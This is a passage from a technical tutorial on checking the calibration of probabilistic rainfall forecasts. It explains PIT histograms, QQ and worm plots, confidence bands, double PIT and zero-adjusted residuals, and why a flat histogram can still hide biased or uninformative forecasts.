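Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U-shape, which meteorologists commonly interpret as a lack of spread, can also be a sign of conditional bias. A conditional bias depends on the situation, such as forecasting too much rain in one kind of weather and too little in another. Gneiting and colleagues therefore say only that a U-shape is "often" associated with narrow distributions.

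Their mean-biased forecaster shows how this works. The outcome is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, as in the tutorial. The forecast has the correct standard deviation but a mean that is wrong by 1, too high in a random half of the cases and too low in the other half. When it is too high, the observations pile up on the left, and when it is too low they pile up on the right. The share of PIT values at or below u is the average of Φ(z + 1) and Φ(z − 1), which gives these expected shares in the ten bins:

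0.200, 0.098, 0.075, 0.065, 0.061, 0.061, 0.065, 0.075, 0.098, 0.200.

This U is deeper than the narrow forecaster's, although every forecast has exactly the right width. The mean PIT is 1/2, so a measure of overall bias shows nothing wrong either.

Widening these forecasts could make the histogram nearly flat, because the variance of the outcome around the forecast mean, averaged over all cases, is 2, while the forecast variance is only 1. Widening is the best option for an analyst who cannot tell in advance which forecasts are too high. But if the errors depend on the season or the wind direction, correcting the mean separately for each situation removes the U shape and keeps the forecasts sharp.

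For rainfall, errors in the forecast chance of rain alone can produce a U-shaped histogram. Suppose a station's winter forecasts all give a dry day the probability p = 0.2 when 40% of days are dry, and its summer forecasts all give p = 0.8 when 60% are dry. The forecasts then have a wet bias in winter and a dry bias in summer, even if their distributions of positive amounts are perfect. Pooling equal numbers of days from the two seasons gives a U-shaped histogram.

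| PIT range | Winter | Summer | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.4/0.2 = 2 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 1.375 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 0.4/0.2 = 2 | 1.375 |

The pooled histogram is a symmetrical U, although neither season's histogram is. The opposite error, in which the forecast chances of rain are too cautious, gives a hump. If 10% of the days are dry when p = 0.2 and 90% are dry when p = 0.8, the heights for the whole year are 0.81, 1.125 and 0.81. It would be a mistake to respond to this hump by narrowing the distribution of positive amounts.

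### Splitting the cases

Plotting separate histograms for different groups of cases can show whether a U shape comes from too little spread or from opposing biases. If the distributions are too narrow everywhere, each group with enough rain on most days has a U-shaped histogram. If wet-biased and dry-biased cases have been pooled, the groups' histograms slope in opposite directions. Bröcker recommends sorting the forecasts by some property of the forecast itself and checking each group, because a reliable forecast should have a flat histogram in every group.

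Bröcker applied this to temperature forecasts and sorted them by their expected ranked probability score. This score penalizes forecast error, and its expected value, calculated from the forecast distribution itself, is low if the forecast is confident. The forecasts with the lowest expected scores were the least reliable, and seemed to have both a bias and too little spread. A single bias correction would have shifted the other forecasts too, so Bröcker concluded that the correction should depend on the expected score.

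For rainfall, it makes sense to group the days by p. In the example with two seasons, this would separate winter from summer even if the analyst had not considered the season. It would also reveal steps at 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the height to the left of each step by p gives the true dry frequency, q. For example, a height of 2 to the left of p = 0.2 means that q = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Splitting the cases by the values of a raw ensemble's own members needs more care. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*, showed that such a split can make a perfectly consistent ensemble look inconsistent. An example is a one-member ensemble in which the member and the observation are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Over all cases, each is the larger half of the time. But among the cases in which the member lies in the upper half of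 the distribution, the observation is below the member 75% of the time. The histogram for these cases indicates a wet bias that does not exist, because selecting high members also selects members that were high by chance.

A larger ensemble reduces the effect, because its mean and its share of dry members vary less by chance. Splitting by season, station or lead time avoids it completely, because none of these depends on the random draws that produced the members. The analyst could also form the groups using a forecast calculated from an earlier model run.

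Splitting by the observed rainfall is always misleading unless the analyst also changes the forecast distribution. The example forecast used to introduce the predictive CDF has F(12) = 0.95. If the analyst keeps only the days with more than 12 mm, every remaining PIT value is above 0.95 and falls in the last tenth, even if the forecasts are perfect. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem as a form of the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster who always predicts disaster does best if the evaluation covers only the cases in which a disaster happened. The paper's remedy is to compare the selected observations with the forecast distribution restricted to outcomes of the selected kind. The wet-case PIT does this for the days with rain, so it can serve as a separate check of the amounts.

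### Shapes, causes and next checks

The table applies when the histogram departs from flatness by more than chance would explain and the forecasts and observations share the same dry threshold. "Left" and "right" refer to low and high PIT values.

| Shape | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Step down at one PIT value | Chance of rain too high, with nearly the same p every day | Compare p with the dry frequency q. The heights should be close to q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) |
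| Slope down to the right | Chance of rain too high; amounts too high; both | Compare the average p with the dry frequency, then draw the wet-case PIT histogram. If that is flat, only the chance of rain is wrong |
| Slope up to the right | Chance of rain too low; amounts too low; both | The same two checks |
| Level on the left, dip in the middle, tall last bar | Censored distribution too narrow; amounts too low in a two-part forecast | If p matches the dry frequency overall, group the days by p. A narrow censored forecast is too sure of rain when p is low and too sure of dry weather when p is high |
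| Level on the left, hump in the middle, short last bar | Censored distribution too wide; amounts too high in a two-part forecast | Group the days by p. A wide censored forecast gives chances of rain that are too cautious at both ends |
| Only the last bar tall, in a dry climate | Chance of rain too low; upper tail too light | Draw the wet-case PIT histogram. If it is flat, the upper tail is not at fault |
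| U-shape | Distributions too narrow; wet-biased and dry-biased cases pooled; gauge error; point gauges compared with grid-box averages | Draw separate histograms by season, station and lead time. Opposite slopes indicate opposing biases. If each group has a U, add the observation error to the forecast and draw the histograms again |
| Hump | Distributions too wide; chances of rain too cautious | Compare p with the dry frequency in groups of low and high p, then draw the wet-case PIT histogram |
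| Tall first bar, low hump, nearly empty last bar | Lower tail too light and upper tail too heavy | Compare the frequencies of light and heavy rain with their forecast probabilities separately |
| Flat | Calibrated forecasts; errors that cancel | Draw separate histograms for groups of similar forecasts |

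## Drawing and reading QQ plots

A QQ plot has no bins, so it can show details that a histogram averages away. Analysts use the name for three different plots, and someone who confuses them can get the sign of a bias backwards or test the wrong kind of calibration.

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Dry days | Kind of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform QQ plot | Uniform quantiles | Sorted PIT values | Random draw between 0 and p | Probabilistic |
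| Normal QQ plot | Standard normal quantiles | Sorted quantile residuals | The same draw, converted to the normal scale | Probabilistic |
| Amount QQ plot | Quantiles of the pooled forecasts, in mm | Sorted observations, in mm | Stay at 0 mm | Marginal |

### Sorted PIT values and the PIT diagram

To draw the uniform QQ plot for n cases:

1. Compute the randomised PIT of each case, with a new random draw for every dry day.
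2. Sort the values from lowest to highest.
3. Plot the i-th smallest value opposite (i − 0.5)/n on the horizontal axis.

Some analysts use i/(n + 1) in the last step, which makes a visible difference only at the two ends. Many statisticians, including Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012) in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, call this a PP plot because both axes show probabilities.

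The PIT diagram shows the same information as the uniform QQ plot, with the axes exchanged. PIT values are on the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve is the share of cases at or below each value. Forecasts with a wet bias have too many low PIT values, so their curve lies above the diagonal in a PIT diagram and below it in a uniform QQ plot. Readers therefore need to know which axes a plot uses before they can judge the direction of a bias.

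The slope of the PIT diagram at any point is the scaled height of the histogram there. For the forecasts whose only fault is giving a dry day a probability of p = 0.6 when 70% of days are dry, the diagram therefore has two straight segments, from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.7) and from there to (1, 1). The coordinates of the corner are the forecast probability and the true frequency of dry days.

As the analyst pools more sets of random draws, a uniform QQ plot approaches the PIT diagram drawn from the interval PIT, with that diagram's axes swapped.

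The alpha score is the area between the PIT diagram and the diagonal, so exchanging the axes doesn't change it. In the example with the corner, the region is a triangle with area (0.7 − 0.6)/2 = 0.05. The area is largest, at 0.5, when every PIT value is 0 or every one is 1. The scores package reports this area by default, so lower is better, but it can also report a version between 0 and 1 in which higher is better. A published alpha score can't be interpreted unless the author states which version it is.

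For the simulated normal forecasters without censoring, the expected alpha score is 0.084 if the forecast is too high by 0.3 and 0.041 if it is 1.3 times too narrow. The narrow forecast scores lower because its curve crosses the diagonal in the middle and stays close to it. Even perfect forecasts have an average score of about 0.31/√n for n independent cases, due to chance. That is 0.003 for 10,000 cases, close to the 0.0037 for the tutorial's ideal forecaster. With 100 cases it is 0.031, so a score of 0.041 would be weak evidence of a fault.

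### Quantile residuals and the normal scale

The quantile residual of a case is

r = Φ⁻¹(u),

where u is its randomised PIT and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0 and a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96. To draw the normal QQ plot, one sorts the residuals and plots the i-th smallest opposite z = Φ⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n), the formula that *Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit* gives for more than ten cases. The points should lie along the line r = z.

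*Illustration*, a topmodels vignette on artificial data, uses simulations to show why this extra room for the tails is useful. One simulation draws 500 outcomes from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and fits a model that assumes normal errors. The histogram mostly shows too many values in the middle, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign that the forecasts are too wide. On the normal QQ plot, the lowest points fall below the line and the highest rise above it, so the outcomes were more extreme than the forecasts allowed. Too few outcomes lie in the tails to raise the end bars of the histogram noticeably.

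For rainfall, only the right-hand tail of the normal QQ plot contains observed amounts. If every forecast gives a dry day a probability p of at least 0.1, then every residual below −1.28 comes from a dry day, and a random draw determines its exact value. With p = 0.6, an unremarkable dry day gets a residual of −3 if the draw gives a PIT of 0.00135. A few stray points at the lower left are therefore no evidence against the forecasts, and other draws would move them. Dunn and Smyth, who introduced these residuals in 1996, recommended making at least four plots with different draws.

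Dry days take up less of the plot on an exponential scale. This scale converts each PIT value u to −ln(1 − u), so 0.6 becomes 0.92, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir describe such plots, called residual quantile plots, as a popular check in extreme value theory because they emphasise the upper tail. The exponential scale is common for amounts above a threshold, while a scale based on the Gumbel distribution is common for block maxima, such as the wettest day of each year. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (2026) lists several studies that use the exponential version. The exponential scale is better for checking forecasts of heavy rain than the normal scale, which stretches the randomly drawn values for dry days at the lower end as much as the values for heavy rain at the upper end.

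### Shift, slope and curvature

Suppose the outcome is normal, and the forecast is too high by b and has s times the true standard deviation, with b measured in true standard deviations. The points of the normal QQ plot then lie on the straight line

r = (z − b)/s.

A forecast that is too high by 0.3 gives a line parallel to the diagonal and 0.3 below it. A forecast that is 1.3 times too narrow gives a line through the origin with slope 1.3.

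The normal QQ plot therefore separates bias from spread better than a histogram does. The forecast that is 1.5 too high and 1.3 times too wide has no hump in its histogram. In the QQ plot, its points follow a line that has a slope of 1/1.3 = 0.77 and passes 1.15 below the origin, so both faults are visible.

A worm plot makes small departures easier to see by plotting r − z instead of r, which turns the diagonal into a horizontal line at zero. Van Buuren and Fredriks (2001) named the plot and used it to check growth charts for children.

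| Fault in the forecast | Normal QQ plot | Worm plot |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Parallel to the diagonal, below it | Level, below zero |
| Too low | Parallel to the diagonal, above it | Level, above zero |
| Too narrow | Straight, slope above 1 | Rises to the right |
| Too wide | Straight, slope below 1 | Falls to the right |
| Tails too light | Below the line at the left end, above it at the right end | Left end down, right end up |
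| Tails too heavy | Above the line at the left end, below it at the right end | Left end up, right end down |
| Too little right skew | Bends up at both ends | U-shape |
| Too much right skew | Bends down at both ends | Inverted U |

topmodels has a similar summary table, with question marks beside some of its entries for spread. The formula above confirms that the points of a forecast that is too narrow cross the line from below, and those of a forecast that is too wide cross it from above.

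These patterns apply only when the reference line is unbiased. The topmodels function for QQ plots draws r = z by default, but according to *Q-Q Plots for Quantile Residuals* it can also draw a line through the quartiles of the residuals. That line follows the shift and slope of the points, so a biased or badly scaled forecast can appear to fit perfectly. The quartile line is therefore suitable only for checking curvature.

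Censoring bends the straight lines. Take the underdispersed censored forecaster, whose distribution before censoring is 1.3 times too narrow while p and the dry frequency are both one half. The dry days have random PIT values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, exactly as they should be, so their residuals follow the diagonal. The wet days keep the residuals they would have had without censoring:

r = z for z < 0, and r = 1.3z for z > 0.

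The plot therefore has a kink at the origin, with slope 1 in the dry half and 1.3 in the wet half. A worm plot of the same residuals is level up to zero and then rises with slope 0.3. A reader who expects a spread error to produce a straight line might mistake the kink for a curve bending up at the right and conclude that the forecast needs a different skewness. Censoring also halves the alpha score, from 0.041 to 0.021.

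The dry side of the plot also distorts a bias. If the censored forecast is too high by 0.3, the wet points lie 0.3 below the diagonal, but the gap shrinks to 0.17 at z = −1 and 0.11 at z = −2. The size of a shift or slope should therefore be read from the wet side. When p varies from day to day, wet and dry cases mix over part of the range and the kink becomes a gradual bend.

A steep slope can come from errors in the mean as well as from forecasts that are too narrow. The forecaster described earlier has the right spread, but a mean that is too high by 1 in a random half of the cases and too low by 1 in the rest. The expected residual is then 1.85 at z = 1.28 and 2.69 at z = 2, close to the values for a forecast that is 1.4 times too narrow. A normal QQ plot is no better than a histogram at separating these two faults, so the analyst still has to split the cases into groups.

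### Observed amounts against pooled forecasts

The amount QQ plot compares the distribution of all the observed amounts with the average of the forecast distributions. To draw it:

1. Average the forecast CDFs of all n cases. The result gives, for each amount y, the average forecast probability of at most y.
2. Sort the observations, leaving dry days at zero.
3. For the i-th smallest observation, find the lowest amount at which the averaged CDF reaches (i − 0.5)/n. This is zero if the averaged CDF at zero is already that high.
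4. Plot the observation opposite that amount.

For ensembles with the same number of members every day, one can pool the members from all days and use their quantiles. The forecasts and observations must use the same dry threshold, as for a histogram.

Suppose 70% of the observations are dry but the forecasts give an average dry probability of 60%. Of every 100 points, 60 lie at the origin. The next ten have a positive forecast quantile and an observation of zero, so they lie along the horizontal axis. The last 30 are positive on both axes. If the dry percentages were swapped, ten points would lie along the vertical axis instead.

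The length of the run depends on the forecast amounts. If every forecast has p = 0.6 and a tail that halves every 4 mm, its 70% quantile is 4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) = 1.66 mm, so the run extends from 0 to 1.66 mm. If the observed amounts on wet days also follow the forecast distribution of positive amounts exactly, the remaining points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal and 1.66 mm below it. An analyst might then subtract 1.66 mm from the forecast amounts, although the only error is in the chance of rain.

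The main advantage of this plot is that both axes are in millimetres, so a forecaster can see directly whether, for example, the pooled forecasts contain too few falls above 30 mm. But it tests only marginal calibration, so shuffling the forecasts among the days would not change the plot.

At the station whose forecasts give too high a chance of rain in winter and too low a chance in summer, the average forecast probability of a dry day and the observed frequency of dry days are both 0.5 over the whole year. If the distribution of positive amounts is the same in both seasons, the QQ plot of amounts follows the diagonal exactly, even though the PIT histogram is U-shaped. A study that shows only a QQ plot in millimetres has therefore not shown that its forecast chances of rain were right on the days they were issued for.

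### Bands around the line

Sorted points do not scatter independently around the line. If one point lies above it, its neighbours probably do as well, so random variation in a short record often produces smooth bends that look like real faults. A band shows how large such bends can be. For a uniform or normal QQ plot of independent cases, one can simulate it as follows:

1. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. These are the randomised PIT values of a perfect forecast, whatever the values of p.
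2. Convert them to the normal scale if the plot uses it, and sort them.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and for each rank take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

For an amount QQ plot, the analyst converts each random number to a rainfall amount under that day's forecast before sorting.

With 1,000 cases, the band on the normal scale extends about 0.08 either side of the line at z = 0 and about 0.17 at z = 2. The highest residual can lie anywhere from 2.68 to 4.05. If every day has the forecast with p = 0.6 and a tail that halves every 4 mm, that range corresponds to 27 to 56 mm of rain on the wettest day. A single point far from the line at the upper end is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration.

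These limits are pointwise, so each applies to one rank at a time, like the limits for single histogram bars. The documentation of *geom_* and stat_* for Producing Quantile Residual Q-Q Plots with 'ggplot2'* describes two alternatives. The first, a simultaneous band based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, has a 95% probability of containing all the points if the forecasts are perfect. For 1,000 cases it allows a deviation of 0.043 in the PIT at every point. The upper limit is therefore infinite on the normal scale above a PIT of 0.957, or z = 1.72, and points there cannot cross it, however many extreme downpours occur. The second is a tail-sensitive band, which is a better choice when heavy rain is the main concern.

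The R package *qqtest* simulates 1,000 samples by default to shade pointwise limits on a QQ plot. It can also draw a few of the simulated plots individually, which helps the analyst learn what bends that arise by chance look like.

The topmodels function can plot a separate interval for the random draws on dry days, from 250 repetitions by default. This interval shows how far the points move when only the random numbers change. It does not measure how far they would move with another season's weather. An analyst who mistakes it for a confidence band will find significant faults in perfect forecasts, especially in wet climates, where the interval is very narrow because there are few dry days to randomise.

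If the cases depend on one another, the analyst can resample blocks of days instead, as for a histogram.

### Three-day rainfall in Innsbruck

In the topmodels package's rainfall example, the Innsbruck *Illustration*, an unsuitable and a suitable model produce clearly different plots. The example builds on *Heteroscedastic Censored and Truncated Regression with crch*, by Messner, Mayr and Zeileis. The observations are three-day rainfall totals from Innsbruck Airport in Austria, from January 2000 to September 2013. The forecasts come from an 11-member ensemble and were issued 5 to 8 days ahead. The example takes square roots of all the amounts and leaves out cases where all members give the same forecast.

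Both models start from the ensemble mean:

- The linear model assumes a normal distribution with the same width on every day. It has no zero mass and gives positive probability to negative values.
- The censored logistic model takes its location from the ensemble mean and its scale from the ensemble's standard deviation.

The linear model's PIT histogram is skewed, and the censored model's is roughly flat. (The vignette's text mistakenly labels both as the linear model.) On the normal scale with 50 bins, the linear model has too many residuals between −2 and 0 and too few between 0 and 2. Its normal QQ plot bends up at both ends, and its worm plot is U-shaped. The censored model's points roughly follow the line in the QQ plot and stay roughly level around zero in the worm plot.

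The bend at the left end comes from the dry cases. If the linear model predicts a mean m with standard deviation σ on the square-root scale, an observation of zero has the residual −m/σ, the lowest possible under that forecast because rainfall can't be negative. The dry cases therefore collect at moderately negative values and the far left tail is nearly empty, which lifts the lowest points above the line. According to the table of shapes, this bend would indicate a distribution with too little right skew, which is also the vignette's interpretation. The more basic fault is that the model allows negative rainfall.

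The fault from ignoring censoring is easy to see at Innsbruck because many of the three-day totals are zero. It is harder to see when few outcomes are censored. In one simulation in the companion *Illustration*, outcomes are censored at 0 and 100, but on average only about 2% of them reach each limit. The fault of a linear model that ignores this censoring is barely visible in the histogram and only weakly visible in the QQ plot.

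The vignette fits the models and draws the plots with the same data, so the good result for the censored model shows that a censored logistic distribution suits Innsbruck rainfall, not how well the model would predict new cases. With so few coefficients and so many cases, plots for new cases would probably look similar. The cases also overlap. topmodels' *Precipitation Observations and Forecasts for Innsbruck* lists 4,977 rows for a period of 5,009 days, so there is nearly one three-day total for each day, and successive totals share two days of rain. Confidence lines that assume independent cases are therefore too close together. If the overlap reduced the effective number of cases to a third, the lines should be about 1.7 times as far from the reference line.

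### Double PIT residuals

Random draws are a nuisance in a QQ plot, because they decide where every dry point goes. Yang avoids them by applying a second transform to the plain PIT. If every forecast is right, the plain PIT has the distribution function H(s), which is s times the share of cases with p at most s. Applying H to the plain PIT values therefore makes them uniform, by the same algebra that makes the PIT of a continuous variable uniform. The double PIT residual of a case with observation y is

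F(y) × (share of all cases in the record with p ≤ F(y)).

The table applies this to the six days from the earlier comparison of PIT versions.

| Forecast p | Observed rain | Plain PIT | Share of cases with p at or below it | Double PIT residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 mm | 0.55 | 3/6 | 0.275 |
| 0.35 | 0 mm | 0.35 | 3/6 | 0.175 |
| 0.35 | 4 mm | 0.675 | 5/6 | 0.563 |
| 0.60 | 0 mm | 0.60 | 5/6 | 0.500 |
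| 0.60 | 12 mm | 0.95 | 6/6 | 0.950 |
| 0.90 | 0 mm | 0.90 | 6/6 | 0.900 |

Double PIT residuals are the same on every run, and the analyst can plot them on the uniform or the normal scale. But a single residual is harder to interpret than a PIT value. The 4 mm that fell on the first day was slightly above the middle of its forecast distribution, yet its double PIT residual is 0.275, and this would change if more days were added to the record. On the last day the forecast gave a 90% chance of dry weather and no rain fell, yet the residual is 0.900, which looks like the value for an unusually wet day. Only the distribution of all the residuals is informative, and a straight QQ plot does not establish probabilistic calibration in the usual sense.

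The method also requires p to vary between cases. If every forecast has p = 0.6, every dry day has a plain PIT of 0.6, the share is 1, and the double PIT residual is still 0.6. The dry days still form a spike, and the QQ plot has a long horizontal run at 0.6 even if the forecasts are perfect. Yang's theory assumes that p varies continuously. A climatological forecast with a fixed p violates this assumption completely, and a raw ensemble violates it less severely. With 11 members, p can take only 12 values, so the dry days collect in at most 12 clumps. The method works best for postprocessed forecasts whose p depends smoothly on the ensemble.

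A band for these residuals must come from simulated wet and dry days, because each case has its own distribution and only the pooled residuals are uniform. For each case, the analyst draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, sets the plain PIT to the larger of u and p, and then applies the formula.

Yang tested the residuals on data simulated from a two-part model, with 500 cases, and compared the correct model with a wrongly chosen Tweedie model. The points followed the line under the correct model and departed from it under the Tweedie model, more clearly when 19% of the outcomes were zero than when 59% were. Dry days carry no information about rainfall amounts, and removing random draws from the residuals does not add any.

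Yang examined a year of medical spending by 29,784 people, of whom 65.8% spent nothing. A Tweedie model gave most people a probability above 0.7 of spending nothing, and the upper end of its QQ plot departed from the diagonal. A two-part model with gamma-distributed amounts had an upper tail that was too light. Replacing the gamma distribution with a more flexible, longer-tailed one brought the points close to the diagonal, and data from the following year led to the same choice of model. Gamma distributions are also common in rainfall forecasts, so the upper end of their QQ plots deserves the same attention.

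Yang and Lee's *Assessment Tools for Regression Models with Discrete and Semicontinuous Outcomes* presents an R package that computes the residuals for censored normal, Tweedie and two-part models. Its function for two-part models also accepts p and the wet-case PIT values directly, so it works with rainfall forecasts from any other software.

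## What a flat histogram does not rule out

If every forecast is right, the PIT histogram is flat apart from chance variation, but several kinds of poor forecast also give a flat histogram. For rainfall, the probability mass at zero makes some of these failures more likely.

### Wrong amounts inside the last bar

In a hypothetical dry region, every forecast gives a dry day the probability p = 0.9, and 90% of days are dry. On wet days, the true chance of exceeding an amount halves with every extra 4 mm, but the forecast chance halves only every 8 mm, so the forecast rain amounts are twice as large as they should be. The forecasts give a 2.5% chance of more than 16 mm on any day, but that much rain falls on only 0.6% of days.

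The ten-bin PIT histogram of these forecasts is flat. Every wet day has a PIT above 0.9 and falls in the last bar, which holds 10% of the cases. The dry days fill the other nine bars evenly. Any other continuous distribution of positive amounts would give the same ten bars.

Finer bins can reveal the error. With 20 bins, the wet days occupy the last two, which hold 7.5% and 2.5% of the cases instead of 5% each. But if p were 0.95, even 20 bins would leave all the wet days in one bin. Having some forecasts with a lower p also helps. If half the forecasts have p = 0.95 and the other half p = 0.8, the last two of ten bins hold 12.5% and 7.5%. That difference is clear in a record of 1,000 days but could be due to chance in a record of 200.

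The alpha score, the area between the PIT diagram and the diagonal, is even less sensitive. Errors in the amounts affect only the wet days, a share 1 − p of cases, and move their PIT values only within a range of width 1 − p. The area is therefore multiplied by (1 − p)². Doubling the amounts would give a score of 0.167 if it rained every day, but with p = 0.9 the score is 0.0017, which is less than the average of about 0.01 that perfect forecasts get by chance in a record of 1,000 days with randomised PIT values.

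A normal QQ plot shows the miscalibration more clearly than the histogram. Where perfect forecasts would have a residual of 2.33, the doubled forecasts have an expected residual of 1.86, well outside the 95% band for 1,000 days.

Vogel and colleagues say their histograms focus on the calibration of rain amounts rather than the chance of rain. How well that description fits depends on the climate. With p = 0.9, nine of the ten bars contain no information about amounts.

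### Errors that cancel between groups

At another station, every forecast gives a dry day probability p = 0.5. In the cool half of the year 60% of days are dry, and in the warm half 40% are. The forecast distribution of rainfall on wet days is correct in both seasons, and under it the probability of exceeding an amount halves with every extra 4 mm in the cool season and every extra 8 mm in the warm season.

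| | Cool season | Warm season | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of a dry day | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dry days | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Histogram height to the left of 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Histogram height to the right of 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Forecast chance of more than 16 mm | 3.1% | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Days with more than 16 mm | 2.5% | 15% | 8.8% |

The pooled histogram is flat with any number of bins. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability. For dry days, it has a single point at 50% on both axes, which is on the diagonal. For falls above 16 mm, it has two points slightly off the diagonal, but with 500 days in each season, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Splitting the record by season shows the miscalibration much more clearly, because a dry frequency of 60% is more than four standard deviations from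 the forecast 50%.

The dry probabilities are miscalibrated because the forecasts differ between seasons in the rainfall amounts they predict. If the tails were the same in every season, the forecaster would issue one forecast all year, and the distribution of outcomes over the year would match it exactly. The forecasts would then be auto-calibrated, although they would ignore the season.

Bias and excess width can also cancel in the histogram, leaving it nearly flat. Hamill devised an example for *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, and warns in its abstract that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat rank histogram. In the version by Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A third of the forecasts are centred 0.5 too high, a third are centred 0.5 too low, and the rest have the right centre but a standard deviation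 of 1.3. The two biased groups together give a U-shaped histogram, and the wide group gives a humped one. When all three groups are combined, 10.1% of the cases fall in the first tenth of the PIT range and 10.2% in the fifth, close to the 10% expected in each if the histogram were flat.

All of these forecasts are wrong, yet the PIT diagram stays within 0.0032 of the diagonal. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two, would need about 180,000 independent cases to detect a departure that small.

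The same simulation includes an "unfocused" forecaster whose histogram is exactly flat in the long run. Each forecast is an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. Here a check of marginal calibration shows the fault. The pooled forecasts have a variance of 2.5 and the pooled outcomes a variance of 2, so a plot of observed against pooled forecast quantiles departs from the diagonal.

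Mitchell and Wallis (2011) objected that the artificial data in such examples bear little resemblance to real time series. Gneiting and colleagues call their own forecasters caricatures, but say situation-dependent biases are common in practice. The two-season example supports that claim, since it requires only a forecaster who adjusts the predicted rain amounts for the season but not the chance of rain.

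Flat histograms at individual gauges also don't show whether the forecasts are right for several gauges together. Hamill makes this point in his abstract about ensembles with the correct variance at each grid point but the wrong covariances between points. For example, two gauges might always be dry on the same days, half of all days, while the ensemble treats them as independent. Each gauge can have a flat histogram, but the ensemble gives only a 25% chance that both are dry. In a ten-bar histogram for their combined rainfall, the first two bars therefore each hold 20% of the cases instead of 10%. River flow forecasters should therefore check the catchment total as well.

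### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A climatological forecast can have a flat histogram without cancelling errors. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that, judged by PIT uniformity, such a forecast is as well calibrated as an idealised perfect weather model.

For example, suppose high pressure covers a region on half of all days and it never rains then, while 20% of the other days are dry. The climatological forecast gives a 0.6 probability of no rain every day. An informed forecast gives a probability of 1 under high pressure and 0.2 otherwise. If both forecasts also give the correct distribution of rainfall amounts on wet days, both have flat histograms, but a farmer can use only the informed forecast to identify which days are safe for making hay.

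The climatological forecast is auto-calibrated, so no calibration check based only on the forecasts and outcomes can fault it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* describes such a forecast as ideal relative to no information. A scoring rule does distinguish the climatological forecaster from the informed one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For dry days, the climatological forecaster scores 0.24 and the informed one scores 0.08.

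A miscalibrated forecast can score better than a calibrated one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates a whole distribution by adding up the Brier score over all thresholds, and lower values are better. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused one were miscalibrated, but they scored better than the calibrated climatological one because they used the current state of the atmosphere.

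### Outliers close to zero

A good overall fit can also hide individual cases that the forecast got badly wrong. In *A residual for outlier identification in zero adjusted regression models*, Pereira, Rodrigues and colleagues (2018) showed that quantile residuals can miss one kind of outlier, a small positive value where the model expected either zero or a much larger amount.

Because the forecast gives zero rain a probability p, any positive amount has a PIT above p, and its quantile residual cannot be lower than Φ⁻¹(p). For example, a forecast for a station that a tropical cyclone may miss could give a 30% chance of no rain, a 0.1% chance of a positive amount below 1 mm, and a 69.9% chance of very heavy rain. If the gauge records just under 1 mm, perhaps because debris has blocked it, the PIT is 0.301 and the quantile residual is −0.52, so the day does not look unusual in the histogram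 or the QQ plot.

Randomising the residuals of dry days makes such outliers harder to spot, though it does not cause them, since wet-day residuals involve no random draw. The dry-day residuals fill the part of the plot below Φ⁻¹(p), so the residual for a surprising small amount of rain lies just above those of many ordinary dry days.

Pereira and colleagues modelled the essay scores of 1,000 applicants who took Brazil's national secondary school exam in 2014. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and 51 applicants scored zero. A plot of the quantile residuals showed no sign of a poor model. However, one applicant scored 0.12, while the model's expected score for that applicant, given a positive score, was 0.437. The applicant's quantile residual was unremarkable because the model's probability of a zero was 3.7%.

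To make the problem more obvious, they supposed that someone had recorded the score as 0.001 by mistake. The quantile residual was then only −1.81, although the model gave a positive score below 0.01 a probability of about two in a billion. Removing this case changed four of the model's estimated coefficients by more than 14%, one of them by 52%.

Their remedy is the zero adjusted quantile residual. In terms of the wet-case PIT, v, which locates an observed amount within the forecast distribution of positive amounts, it is

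Φ⁻¹((1 − p)v) if v is below 0.5, and

Φ⁻¹(p + (1 − p)v) if v is above 0.5.

The first line uses the forecast probability that the amount is above zero but no greater than the amount observed. The second line is the ordinary quantile residual. The new residual is −3.09 in the cyclone example and −7.86 for the misrecorded essay.

In simulations with 100 cases each, an average of 2.24% of residuals fell below −2, close to the 2.28% expected of a normal variable, so the usual cut-offs still apply. For rainfall, however, the theory behind these cut-offs supports a cut-off of 2 only when p is below about 0.95.

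According to the paper, the new residual equals the ordinary one whenever the ordinary one is positive. This fails when p is large. For example, with p = 0.6 and v = 0.1, the ordinary residual is 0.36 and the new one is −1.75. The two agree when the amount is above the median of the forecast's positive amounts.

The new residual is undefined for dry days, so surprising dry days need a separate check against p. The residual is also unlikely to flag much in ordinary daily rainfall, where small positive amounts are common and most forecasts allow for them. It is more useful for totals over a month or a large catchment.

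### What probabilistic calibration implies

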